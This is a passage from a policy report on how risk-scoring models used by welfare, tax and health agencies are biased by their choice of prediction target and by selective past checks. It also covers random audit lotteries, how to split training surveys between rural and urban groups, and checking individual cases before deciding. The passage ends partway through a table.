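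Adding inputs without changing the prediction target can backfire. Parikh and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding measures of social hardship to the Medicare score lowered predicted spending and did not reduce payment inequities for rural people. Because V24 already overpredicts rural spending, a more accurate spending model would tend to lower rural scores. The researchers also suggest separate weights for rural patients, but these would probably lower those scores too if CMS fitted them to spending.

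Nor would a new target be enough if the records stayed incomplete, since even the models fitted to deaths underpredicted them for rural people.

Auditors should therefore examine a score's target as well as its errors. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model can meet group fairness criteria while predicting the wrong quantity, and proposes a statistical test for this fault. If a model fails the test, the planner has to reconsider the target, even if the model meets the fairness criteria. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to record who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why any stand-in represents the real goal.

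## Outcomes known only for people the agency checked

An agency's files don't include offences that nobody looked for, just as Medicare's score doesn't include illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. Models that predict benefit fraud, tax evasion or breaches of housing rules therefore reflect whom inspectors chose to visit in the past as well as who breaks the rules. The agency also uses the scores to decide whom to check next, which affects the data for the next version of the model.

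### How past checks become future suspicion

Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants, and 10% of each group break the rules. An agency makes 800 checks a year, at random within each group, but it has always checked group A three times as often as group B. To plan the second year, it calculates recorded offences per head in each group, counting everyone it did not check as honest.

| | Group A | Group B |
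|---|---|---|
| Checks in year 1 | 600 | 200 |
| Offences found in year 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Recorded offences per 1,000 people | 6 | 2 |
| Year 2 finds, if checks follow the record in proportion | 60 | 20 |
| Year 2 finds, if all checks go to the highest scores | 80 | 0 |
| Two-year record under the highest-scores rule | 140 | 20 |

After the first year, group A looks three times as dishonest as group B. If the agency divides the next 800 checks in proportion to the record, the ratio stays at three to one indefinitely, and each year's results seem to confirm it. If it checks only the people with the highest scores, group B gets no checks and the ratio grows to seven to one.

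Dividing offences by checks removes the error here, because 60 out of 600 and 20 out of 200 are both 10%. Training the model only on people the agency checked has the same effect. But both methods work only if inspectors choose whom to check at random within each group, and they rarely do. Suppose group B's 200 checks all followed tip-offs, and three in ten tip-offs were right. The agency would find 60 offences in 200 checks, and group B would look three times as dishonest as group A.

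A profiling model could underestimate or overestimate risk in remote villages. If inspectors make the long journey only when they have strong suspicions, detected fraud will look unusually low per resident and unusually high per inspection.

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of this distortion in four scores that predict reoffending. They used arrest records from Harris County, Texas, to match people by age, sex and past arrests. Black people scored higher than White people with similar arrests, by 0.5–2.8% of each score's full range.

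The researchers then estimated total offences, including those that had not led to an arrest, by dividing arrests by the arrest rate. For example, 30 arrests imply 300 offences if one in ten leads to an arrest, and 600 if one in twenty does. The arrest rates came from national surveys that ask people about their own drug use and drink-driving and about crimes against them. When the researchers matched people on these fuller records, the gap between Black and White people grew to 4.5–11.0 points. These figures are rough because the added offences are simulated and the surveys are not specific to Harris County.

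### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help choose about 1,000 of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate each year. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and, through a mistake by the city, the training data. The model turned 315 inputs, including age, Dutch skills and caseworkers' remarks on appearance, into a score from 0 to 1. Its training data came from people the city had already investigated. The label "fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

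The reporters first compared the scores of different groups of real people in the training data, such as men and women. They then made two copies of the data that differed in a single fact, such as listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. This isolates the effect of one input, but it creates some unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The reporters counted the top tenth of scores as high-risk.

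People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score as they would have been with good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men, and people with money problems more than twice as likely as those without. Scores fell steadily with age. When the reporters combined several characteristics, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high-risk score as a single Dutch man.

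These figures do not show that the scores were wrong. The city withheld the labels, so Lighthouse Reports could not compare error rates between groups or rule out that the high-scoring groups broke the rules more often. The training data were also unrepresentative because the city had mixed random checks with tip-offs, themed investigations of particular groups, and people the model had picked. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in the city's random checks.

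The data were sparsest for young people. People under 27 make up about 7% of recipients, so a representative file would have contained about 880 of them. The actual file contained 52, yet age was the model's most important input. Even a random sample of 52 people would measure a group's rate only to within about 14 percentage points, and these 52 may have come from tip-offs or themed investigations. A group can therefore get high scores even if inspectors seldom checked it.

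Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, checks guided by the model would find one in about 32%, and about two-thirds of the people it picked would have broken no rule. The city changed the inputs four times, could not remove the bias and stopped using the model in 2021. Amsterdam later spent years trying to build an unbiased model, according to Lighthouse Reports.

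### Sweden's random sample

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency kept its random checks separate, which made it possible to compare error rates. Its model scored applications for a benefit that pays parents to stay at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which 5,082 were chosen by the model and 1,047 at random. The table compares each group with its opposite as a ratio, so 1 would mean equal treatment.

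| Group | Chance of selection | Chance of selection with no mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| People with a foreign background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| People without a degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| People with below-median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence against the model is strongest for women. They made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, and the model was right about them less often. For the other three groups the measures conflict, since the model wrongly selected their members more often but was also right about them more often. All four groups still made up a larger share of the model's selections than of the mistakes in the random sample.

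The model would have passed the fairness test that the agency itself designed. A group fails the first step only if its share of the model's selections is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. If half of all applicants are women, the model could select almost four times as many women as men and still pass. The agency replied that wrongful selection is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But the investigation is itself a burden and can delay a family's payments.

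### Tax audits in the United States

Research on the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives the clearest evidence about rural places. In 2019 Kim Bloomquist, a former IRS economist, estimated the audit rate in every county. The highest rate was in Humphreys County, Mississippi, which is poor, rural and mostly Black. It was 51% higher than the rate in Loudoun County, a rich suburban county in Virginia. The five most-audited counties were all rural, mostly Black and in the Deep South, but poor White counties in eastern Kentucky also had high rates.

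Much of this pattern comes from the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers that more than half of taxpayers in Humphreys County claimed. The IRS often audited people who claimed the credit, mostly by post. The county figures therefore show that audits fell heavily on poor rural places, but not that a rural claimant was more likely to be audited than a similar claimant in a city.

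In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. The disparity came mainly from different audit rates by race among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit.

The IRS also audits some returns at random for research. These audits show what people owe whether or not their returns look suspicious, so the researchers could use them to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Selecting the claimants with the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants. Selecting returns to avoid audits that find nothing owed, or to pursue wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, tended to raise those rates. The choice of target seems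 to have caused the gap more than skewed audit records did. In September 2023 the IRS told Congress that it would substantially reduce audits of the credit by mail.

### Benefit checks in the United Kingdom

Since 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Advances are repayable sums for people waiting for their first payment. The model refers high-risk requests to staff, who approve or refuse them without knowing that the model sent them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups on two measures for the year to March 2025. It counts a referral as correct if staff refused the advance.

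| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Multiplying a group's referral rate by the share of its referrals that were wrong gives the share of all its requests that the model wrongly referred. Requests from non-UK nationals were therefore at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly referred as those from UK nationals, and requests from people aged 55–65 more than 2.8 times as likely as those from people aged 35–44. The department saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination, partly because a wrong referral typically delayed payment by only one day, but it promised to retrain the model.

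It could not test for race, sex or disability, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions. In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors EU citizens' rights in the UK, reported that DWP had shown it evidence that the model does not use nationality as an input (IMA, 2026). If so, the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals comes from other facts that differ between them and UK nationals.

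The model has saved little money. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the department told Parliament the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, or at most about £700 per refusal. The department credits its other controls with preventing much more fraud.

The department is now extending the approach to people who already receive the benefit. PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reported that the department set up a team in 2022 to run Targeted Case Reviews, which look for errors in existing claims, and that the programme will continue until 2031. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making every decision.

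A month earlier, a minister had told Parliament that the department does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The two statements are compatible because a review looks for incorrect payments and is not a fraud investigation, though the difference may be small for the person under review. If the new model is trained on past reviews, it will also learn whatever pattern staff followed in choosing which claims to review.

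None of these European analyses compared town and country, so they do not show whether rural claimants face more or fewer wrongful checks.

### Reserving some checks for a lottery

An agency can correct its record by choosing some cases at random, so that everyone has a known chance of a check. It then weights each offence it finds by one divided by that person's chance of being checked. In the first year of the example, the agency checked 6% of group A and 2% of group B. The 60 offences found in group A count as 60/0.06 = 1,000, and the 20 in group B as 20/0.02 = 1,000, which are the true numbers. The method fails for anyone with no chance of a check, so the rule that sent all 800 checks to group A leaves the agency without the evidence it needs to correct its record.

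The price is a lower yield. Suppose that 10% of claimants break the rules and that the model finds 2.9 times as many offences per check as a lottery, the figure DWP gives for its advances model. An agency with 5,000 checks could expect these results:

| How the agency chooses | Offences found | Honest people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses all 5,000 | 1,450 | 3,550 |
| Model chooses 4,500, lottery chooses 500 | 1,355 | 3,645 |
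| Lottery chooses all 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 |

If the agency set aside a tenth of its checks, it would find at most 95 fewer offences, a drop of about 7%. The actual drop would be smaller, because the agency would give up the lowest-scoring cases the model chose.

The 500 random checks would measure the overall rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. If a fifth of claimants are rural, only about 100 of the checks would cover them, and their rate would be measured to within about 6 points. The agency could give rural claimants a higher chance of a random check and weight the results to compensate, or pool several years of checks.

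The objection to a lottery is that it sends inspectors to people against whom there is no evidence. In the example, 450 honest people would face a check to improve the data. How serious this is depends on the check. In Rotterdam, some checks were requests for bank statements, while in others investigators reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a claimant with a history of suicidal thoughts whose claim the department repeatedly reviewed. An agency can limit the harm by using the lightest check that settles the facts, exempting people it knows to be at risk, and never drawing the same person twice in a short period. The exemptions leave a small, known gap in the data.

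Britain already samples claims to estimate fraud and error in benefits that made up 91% of spending in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026). But there is no formal programme of random enquiries for advances, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a letter from the department to Parliament. This helps explain why the official estimate of fraud in advances ranges from nothing to £60 million a year. The department has made a start by using a random control group to check its model.

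Even in a random sample, the recorded outcomes depend on the judgement of the people who do the checking. In its sample, the Swedish agency labelled every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, although nobody had investigated intent. Nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud under that rule. With a four-day threshold, the share would have been just over 6%.

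### Should agencies profile suspects at all?

Amnesty International does not think better samples solve the problem. Its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls on states to ban risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. The report uses "risk profiling" only for estimates of whether people will break a law or rule, so the ban would not cover a model that chooses whom to help.

Amnesty mainly objects that profiling exposes people to investigation because they resemble past offenders, whatever they have done. Acting on concrete evidence about one person, such as wages that appear in payroll records but not in a claim, is different. Amnesty also argues that neither more data nor technical repairs can remove the bias, because files on people reflect how officials have treated them. Even flawless data would not help if the goal is at fault, since a government that sets out to predict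 benefit fraud directs its scrutiny at poor people. Amnesty rejects random samples as a source of truth for building profiles, partly because it considers the risk of fraud too ill-defined to measure.

Defenders of risk models can reply that an agency with limited staff has to choose somebody. DWP argues that doing nothing would let fraudsters steal public money, and that asking every claimant for proof would delay all the honest ones. On the figures in the last table, random selection would need 14,500 checks to find the 1,450 offences that the model finds with 5,000, and would check 13,050 honest people instead of 3,550. Without a model, agencies would often choose people using tip-offs, themed investigations and staff judgement, which helped to skew Rotterdam's data. In Allegheny County, the racial gap in child protection investigations narrowed after call screeners began to see a score.

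The strength of this reply depends on the model. In the example, an honest person's average chance of a check is 3.7 times as high under the lottery as under the model. Honest members of a group would therefore be worse off under the model only if it selected them for checks more than 3.7 times as often as the average honest person. With a model as weak as Rotterdam's, the same calculation gives a limit of only 1.7, and the migrant mother in the reporters' tests reached the high-risk threshold about 2.6 times as often as the average recipient. The model would probably have left honest people like her worse off than a lottery that found just as many offences. An agency willing to find fewer offences could run a smaller lottery, which would lower the limit further.

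Amnesty's central objection does not depend on this arithmetic. Anyone who believes an agency should never investigate people because they resemble past offenders should prefer random checks, or checks based on evidence about individuals, even if the agency then finds less fraud.

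## Choosing where to collect more training data

The best way to divide extra interviews between places depends on what an interview costs in each place and whose errors the planner most wants to reduce. Extra interviews reduce only the part of a group's error that comes from small samples. On the error curve described earlier, that part is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases.

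### Splitting the budget

Suppose group g makes up a share γ_g of the population, an interview in that group costs c_g, and the agency has a budget B. To make the average error as small as possible, the planner chooses sample sizes n_g that minimize

Σ γ_g × n_g^(−1/2), subject to Σ c_g × n_g = B.

At the best split, the last dollar reduces error equally in every group, because otherwise the planner could gain by moving a dollar from one group to another. One more case in group g lowers the sum by ½ × γ_g × n_g^(−3/2), and a dollar buys 1/c_g of a case. The value of γ_g × n_g^(−3/2)/c_g must therefore be the same in every group, which gives

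n_g proportional to (γ_g/c_g)^(2/3).

If 20% of a country's people are rural and interviews cost the same everywhere, the ratio of rural to non-rural interviews should be 0.2^(2/3) to 0.8^(2/3), or 0.342 to 0.862, which makes 28% of the interviews rural. If a rural interview costs three times as much, the first figure drops to 0.164 and the rural share to 16%. If it costs exactly twice as much, the higher cost cancels out the oversampling of the smaller group, and the best sample matches the population.

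Rolf and colleagues proved a more general rule for equal costs. Each group's share of the population is multiplied by a constant, σ², and then raised to the power 1/(p + 1) to set its relative share of the sample. Here σ² measures how much error a shortage of the group's cases causes, and p is the speed at which error falls as cases are added. If σ² is twice as large for rural households, their share of the sample rises from 28% to 39%. If σ² is the same for all groups but p is 0.2 instead of 0.5, their share is 24%. When groups differ only in size, the rule never gives a smaller-than-average group less than its share of the population, so neglecting a minority is a poor way to maximize overall accuracy unless its cases are expensive.

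Interviewers often can't tell which group a person belongs to until they have paid for the interview, so planners can choose only where to interview. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, give the example of estimating average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 per measurement, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2, and its share of active patients matches the state's. With $1,000, the best plan is to take 152 urban and 424 rural measurements.

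That sample contains too many active people, so the agency must average each group separately, then combine the averages in the state's true proportions. With this correction, the mixed sample is as informative as 529 random measurements from the state. Spending the whole budget at the rural clinic gives the equivalent of 500, and spending it all at the urban clinic gives about 346. The method assumes that inactive people at the two clinics are alike, which a planner should doubt if rural life affects the outcome in ways the groups don't capture.

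### Protecting the worst-served group

A planner may care more about the group with the largest error than about the average error. The table compares four ways to spend $60,000 in an invented case where a city interview costs $20 and a village interview costs $60. Error is the share of the variation in need that the model fails to explain. It is at least 0.3 in cities and 0.5 in villages, and a limited sample adds 3/√n, where n is the number of interviews in that group.

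| Rule | Village interviews | City interviews | Village error | City error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to population | 429 | 1,714 | 0.645 | 0.372 | 0.427 |
| Lowest average error | 364 | 1,908 | 0.657 | 0.369 | 0.426 |
| Equal numbers | 750 | 750 | 0.610 | 0.410 | 0.450 |
| Lowest error for the worst-served group | 966 | 102 | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

The first two rows have almost the same average error, so a planner can shift some interviews to villages with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Rolf and colleagues found the same in real data, where overall error barely changed over a wide range of splits while each group's error changed considerably.

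Compared with sampling equal numbers from each group, the last rule lowers village error by only 0.013 and raises city error by 0.187, because it keeps adding village interviews long after they have stopped helping much. Villages have the highest error mainly because their minimum error is higher, and more interviews can't lower that minimum. A milder way to favour villages is to give their errors extra weight in the average. Counting them double raises the villages' share of the sample from 16% to 23%.

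Any such rule needs estimates of each group's error curve, and a small pilot survey may not be enough to produce them. Rolf and colleagues used 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres to plan a larger sample that would reduce error for the genre with the larger error. On average, the plan did this better than equal or proportional samples. But when they repeated the pilot ten times, the recommended share for one genre in a sample of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82%.

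### Buying cases in batches

An agency that can collect data in stages doesn't need the whole learning curve. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, propose a procedure that requires only an estimate of how much the next batch would help.

1. The planner gives each group a weight and fixes the size of a batch, for example $600.
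2. The agency trains the model on the cases it has and measures accuracy in each group.
3. It estimates how much the weighted total would rise if the next batch came from each group in turn. Cai and colleagues did this by fitting a line through a group's last five accuracy measurements.
4. It buys the batch with the largest estimated gain and repeats the process until the money runs out.

Suppose the agency in the table has spent $54,000 on 400 village and 1,500 city interviews. Another $600 would buy either 10 village interviews, which would lower the average error by 0.00037, or 30 city interviews, which would lower it by 0.00061, so the agency should buy the city interviews. If the planner counted village errors double, the reduction from the village interviews would count as 0.00074, and the agency should buy those instead.

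Cai and colleagues proved that the procedure finds the best split of new cases among groups when each extra case from a group helps less than the one before and cases from one group do not change how much another group's cases help. In simulations with up to ten groups, it also came very close to the best split when the second condition failed.

The main example is a model that detects deforestation in four invented countries from satellite images. The budget is 1,000, and each image costs 1 to label, except in country 3, where it costs 2. Images from one country improve the model in the others, but less than local images do. Country 2's images are only half as informative about country 2 as other countries' images are about their own.

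| Strategy | Images from countries 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Score in 1 | Score in 2 | Score in 3 | Score in 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| In proportion to land area | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Always the worst-served country | 133, 467, 133, 133 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

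Equal and proportional sampling do worse on average because neither accounts for what images cost or how much each one improves the model. Always buying from the worst-served country puts nearly half the budget into country 2, where images help least. The best plan includes no images from country 2, which still scores higher than under equal sampling because the cheaper images from other countries help it too.

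Country 3 loses, however, and as in many remote districts, each case there costs more. The best plan would include images from country 3 only if the planner weighted it more than four times as heavily as each of the others. An adaptive procedure with ordinary weights can therefore leave an expensive region without any training cases, so the planner has to decide beforehand whether that is acceptable.

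Cai and colleagues also simulated genetic risk scores for two populations, one of which was worse served at every sample size. A rule that always collected data from the worse-served population used the entire budget for almost no improvement. In real data, Alloula and colleagues likewise found that some of the groups with the lowest accuracy barely improved when they made up more of the extra training data.

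Evidence that adaptive sampling beats simpler designs is mixed. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that shifting the mix of training cases in the direction of the steepest estimated gain raised accuracy faster than shifting it straight towards equal group sizes. But the researchers chose three starting points where the two directions differed a lot and they expected a large gap in performance, so the results don't show how much the method typically helps.

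In the closest test to a real poverty programme, no strategy for choosing which households to add to the training data was appreciably better than choosing at random, either in overall accuracy or in accuracy for the worst-served region. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (Soman, Aiken and colleagues, 2022) used phone records and a 2018 survey of 4,595 households in Togo to simulate building up the training sample in rounds, 50 times for each strategy. Some strategies favoured households about which the model was least certain, and others favoured regions where it was least accurate. One strategy raised precision by about 1%, but recall fell.

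Soman and colleagues assumed that every interview cost the same, which is realistic for phone surveys but not for visits to remote villages. They don't know whether the result would hold outside Togo or with other kinds of data.

### One survey for the whole country

Togo's agriculture ministry has a small extra budget for the next round of its annual survey, which will provide training data for a satellite-based model of farming. It must choose all the survey locations at once, before any answers come in. Betti and colleagues, some of whom work for Togo's government data team, designed a method for this problem in September 2025.

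Their method scores each possible sample without outcome data. Half of the score is the sum minimized at the start of this section, Σ γ_g × n_g^(−1/2), and half is n^(−1/2), which shrinks as the total sample grows. The method then searches for the lowest-scoring sample within the budget, given that places cost more to sample in regions the survey doesn't already cover. The groups are either administrative regions or sets of places that look alike in satellite images.

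The researchers compared this with three simpler ways to spend the extra money: adding clusters in regions the survey already covers (the usual design), adding as many clusters as possible by starting with the cheapest, and adding clusters at random across the country. They tested the designs on data that already covered whole countries, including soil acidity at 23,683 points in Togo and the Indian consumption data described earlier. The table shows the share of national variation the model explained (R²), with the standard deviation over ten runs. Budgets are in arbitrary units.

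| Extra budget | Usual design | Cheapest clusters | Random clusters | Balanced by region | Balanced by image type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo soil, 100 | 0.10 ± 0.13 | 0.08 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.15 | 0.17 ± 0.04 |
| Togo soil, 1,000 | 0.15 ± 0.07 | 0.13 ± 0.05 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.01 |
| India consumption, 1,000 | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.26 ± 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.27 | 0.18 ± 0.06 |
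| India consumption, 2,000 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.06 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.02 |

The clearest result is that the usual design performs poorly. In India, with a budget of 2,000, balancing by region raised R² from 0.18 to 0.33, a gain much larger than the variation between runs. In Togo, with a budget of 1,000, R² rose from 0.15 to 0.23. But many of the differences are within one standard deviation, especially those between the optimized samples and random clusters. With a budget of 1,000 in India, random clusters did best. An agency that can't run the optimization would get much of the benefit by choosing its extra clusters at random.

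Betti and colleagues recommend balancing the sample by image type in Togo, where this method had the highest average result at every budget they tried. They advise plotting the sample and discussing it with the ministry before using it. They also suggest preliminary tests on related data where possible, because the annual survey measures different things from the data in their simulations. The gains in Togo shrank as unsurveyed regions became more expensive to reach, although the researchers tested only costs up to twice those in the surveyed regions.

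The study's main limit for rural accuracy is that it measured accuracy only for the country as a whole. It didn't compare errors between towns and villages or between regions, so those gaps could have widened even as R² rose. Because the method also weights each region by its share of the population, a small remote region counts for little. A planner worried about one region could raise its weight and then test accuracy there separately.

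### New inputs instead of new cases

Even the model trained on the best sample explained less than a quarter of the variation in Togo's soil, so the satellite images themselves may be the main limit on accuracy. An agency in that position can spend its money on better input data for the cases it already has.

Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues tested a new kind of input in *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026). Google, which employs many of the researchers, trained a neural network to compress data about a place into 330 numbers. The data cover web searches, local businesses and how busy they are, weather and air quality. One test used these numbers to help predict which new mothers in the United States would report symptoms of postpartum depression in a survey of 332,970 women who gave birth between 2012 and 2021.

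The basic model used each mother's state, education, marital status, weight before pregnancy and smoking. The new model replaced the state with the 330 numbers for the urban or rural part of that state. In states with training cases, the AUC rose from 0.622 to 0.624. In states left out of training, it rose about twice as much, which suggests that information about places is most useful where an agency has no cases. The gain disappeared when the researchers trained the model on births up to 2019 and tested it on births in 2020 and 2021.

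The new numbers had a larger effect on who the model selected. The table shows the change in left-out states under two rules, per 100,000 births nationally. One rule selects for follow-up the 20% of mothers with the highest scores. The other sets a cut-off intended to find 80% of cases, however many mothers that selects. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Rule | Group | Change in cases found | Change in false alarms |
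|---|---|---|---|
| Select 20% of mothers | Rural | +157 (72 to 246) | +653 |
| | Urban | −70 (−171 to 32) | −740 |
| | All | +87 (−13 to 191) | −87 |
| Aim to find 80% of cases | Rural | −48 (−87 to −18) | −493 |
| | Urban | +50 (−38 to 134) | +288 |
| | All | +3 (−114 to 102) | −205 |

With capacity fixed at 20%, adding the new inputs moved 810 places from urban to rural mothers for every 100,000 births. About 19% of the rural mothers who gained a place had symptoms, compared with 9% of the urban mothers who lost one. This looks like a better use of the places, but the intervals for urban mothers and for all mothers include zero. Places also shifted towards rural mothers at capacities of 10% and 30%. When the programme instead aimed to find 80% of cases, the new inputs led to fewer false alarms among rural mothers, but also fewer cases found. The same inputs can therefore help or harm a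 rural group, depending on the selection rule.

Some of the shift may have a simpler cause. The basic model had no information on whether a mother lived in a rural area, but the new numbers differed between the urban and rural parts of each state. Muslim and colleagues suggest that a programme could explicitly divide its places between rural and urban mothers, so that the choice of inputs doesn't accidentally determine the split.

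They also projected the results to other countries, estimating that worldwide, a programme with capacity for 20% of mothers would find 337 more rural cases and 214 fewer urban ones per 100,000 births. These projections assume that the model's scores would behave abroad as they do in the United States. The researchers couldn't test this because all their data on mothers and places were American.

Facts about the mothers themselves were much more useful. Adding household income and whether Medicaid paid for the birth raised the AUC to 0.636, and the 330 numbers gave only 15% of that gain. None of the 21 gaps in accuracy between groups defined by race, ethnicity and urban or rural residence closed. Information about an area can shift predicted risk between areas, but it can't distinguish two mothers who live in the same area. Similarly, when Aiken and colleagues predicted household assets in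 four countries, models that used phone records were substantially more accurate than models that used only where people lived.

### Comparing the two

A model may also need more training cases when it is given new inputs. In another test, Muslim and colleagues estimated deaths from cardiovascular disease in American counties. With one year of data, a statistical model using ten census measures was wrong by an average of 42 deaths per county. Adding the 330 numbers raised the error to 48, probably because about 2,500 counties were too few to fit so many weights. In a related task with ten years of data, the model with both sets of inputs generally did best.

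An agency pays for a training interview once, but it pays for a new question every time it scores a household. Suppose a question adds $0.50 to each visit and the programme scores 100,000 rural households. The same $50,000 would pay for 833 more village interviews at $60 each. Adding these to the 364 in the second row of the first table would lower village error from 0.657 to 0.587. The question is the better purchase only if it lowers the floor by more than 0.07. The agency would also have to include the question in a new training survey, because the old cases lack the answer. Satellite images and phone records cost far less per household, so they need to add much less information to be worthwhile.

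### When more interviews do not help

Collecting more cases of the same kind does little to reduce a group's error when that error is already close to its minimum, or when it comes from the prediction target, missing records or selective past checks, as explained earlier. Where capacity is very small, the money may do more good if spent on additional places. A later section compares the two options.

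An agency shouldn't collect some kinds of data even if they would improve the model. Cai and colleagues give as examples records of people's contact with the police and cases where privacy matters more than accuracy. Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting data from a particular group can amount to surveillance or bypass proper consent.

Sampling rules that protect accuracy for small communities also make each household there more likely to be interviewed. Suppose an agency can fund 500 interviews across two districts with 16,000 and 2,000 households and the same cost per interview. The (γ/c)^(2/3) rule gives 400 interviews to the large district and 100 to the small one, so 2.5% of households in the large district and 5% in the small one are interviewed. With equal samples, the shares are 1.6% and 12.5%. If the agency draws a new random sample every year for ten years, about 40% of the small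 district's households will have been interviewed at least once under the first rule, and about 74% under equal samples.

An agency can reduce this burden by pooling several years of answers from the small district, since older answers still show which household characteristics are associated with poverty unless living conditions have changed quickly. It can also exclude recently interviewed households, although in a district of 2,000 it would soon run short of new ones.

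## Checking individual cases before deciding

An agency can check some people's actual circumstances before making decisions, without changing its model. These checks address a kind of error that would remain even if the training survey were unlimited in size.

### What more data cannot settle

More training cases can remove the error due to a small sample, but not the error due to facts the questionnaire leaves out, which statisticians call irreducible error. If 70% of the households that give the same answers are poor, an agency that pays them all wrongly pays 30% of them, however good its model is.

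Prediction error is "irreducible" only relative to the inputs the agency holds. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, use the example of a die, which is random to most people but would be predictable to someone who had measured every movement of the throw. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, likewise argue that anyone who calls an outcome unpredictable should say what information the predictor had.

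Predictions about individuals can remain very uncertain even with a lot of data. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict American children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey answers collected between birth and age nine, and the best model explained 19% of the variation. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. One girl's father had died after the surveys. One boy had spent the term in which his grades were measured doing online school in the basement, where he often played video games. More than the 2,121 training cases available would probably have reduced the error somewhat, but no survey at age nine could have recorded those events.

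An individual check can establish only what is already true, such as whether a household is poor or a field contains a mine, so it cannot show whether someone who lost a job this week will still be out of work in a year.

### Which cases to check

Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, worked out whom to check when an agency cannot check or serve everyone. They conclude that the agency should serve people with the highest scores directly, check those in a band just below, and serve the people it checks only if their need is confirmed. People below the band are neither checked nor served.

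Let α be capacity, as before, and κ the share of the population that the agency can check. F(r) is the share of people with a score of r or less. Two budget equations fix the band's lower edge *a* and upper edge *b*:

F(b) − F(a) = κ

∫ₐᵇ r dF(r) + 1 − F(b) = α.

The first condition sets the size of the band equal to the number of checks. The second counts places. A checked person with score r takes a place with probability r, so the integral is the share of the population that the checks confirm. The term 1 − F(b) is the share served directly.

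If risk is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the agency can check 20% of households and serve 30%, the solution is to check those scoring between *a* = 0.65 and *b* = 0.85. Among 1,000 households, the agency pays the 150 that score above 0.85 without checking them, and about 139 of these are poor. It checks the 200 in the band, finds 150 poor and pays them too. In total, about 289 of the 300 payments are correct, or 96%. Without checks, the agency would pay everyone above 0.70 and make 255 correct payments, or 85%.

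The table compares other ways to use the same 200 checks.

| Scores checked | Poor households found by checks | Households paid directly | Poor among them | Total poor households paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 255 | 255 |
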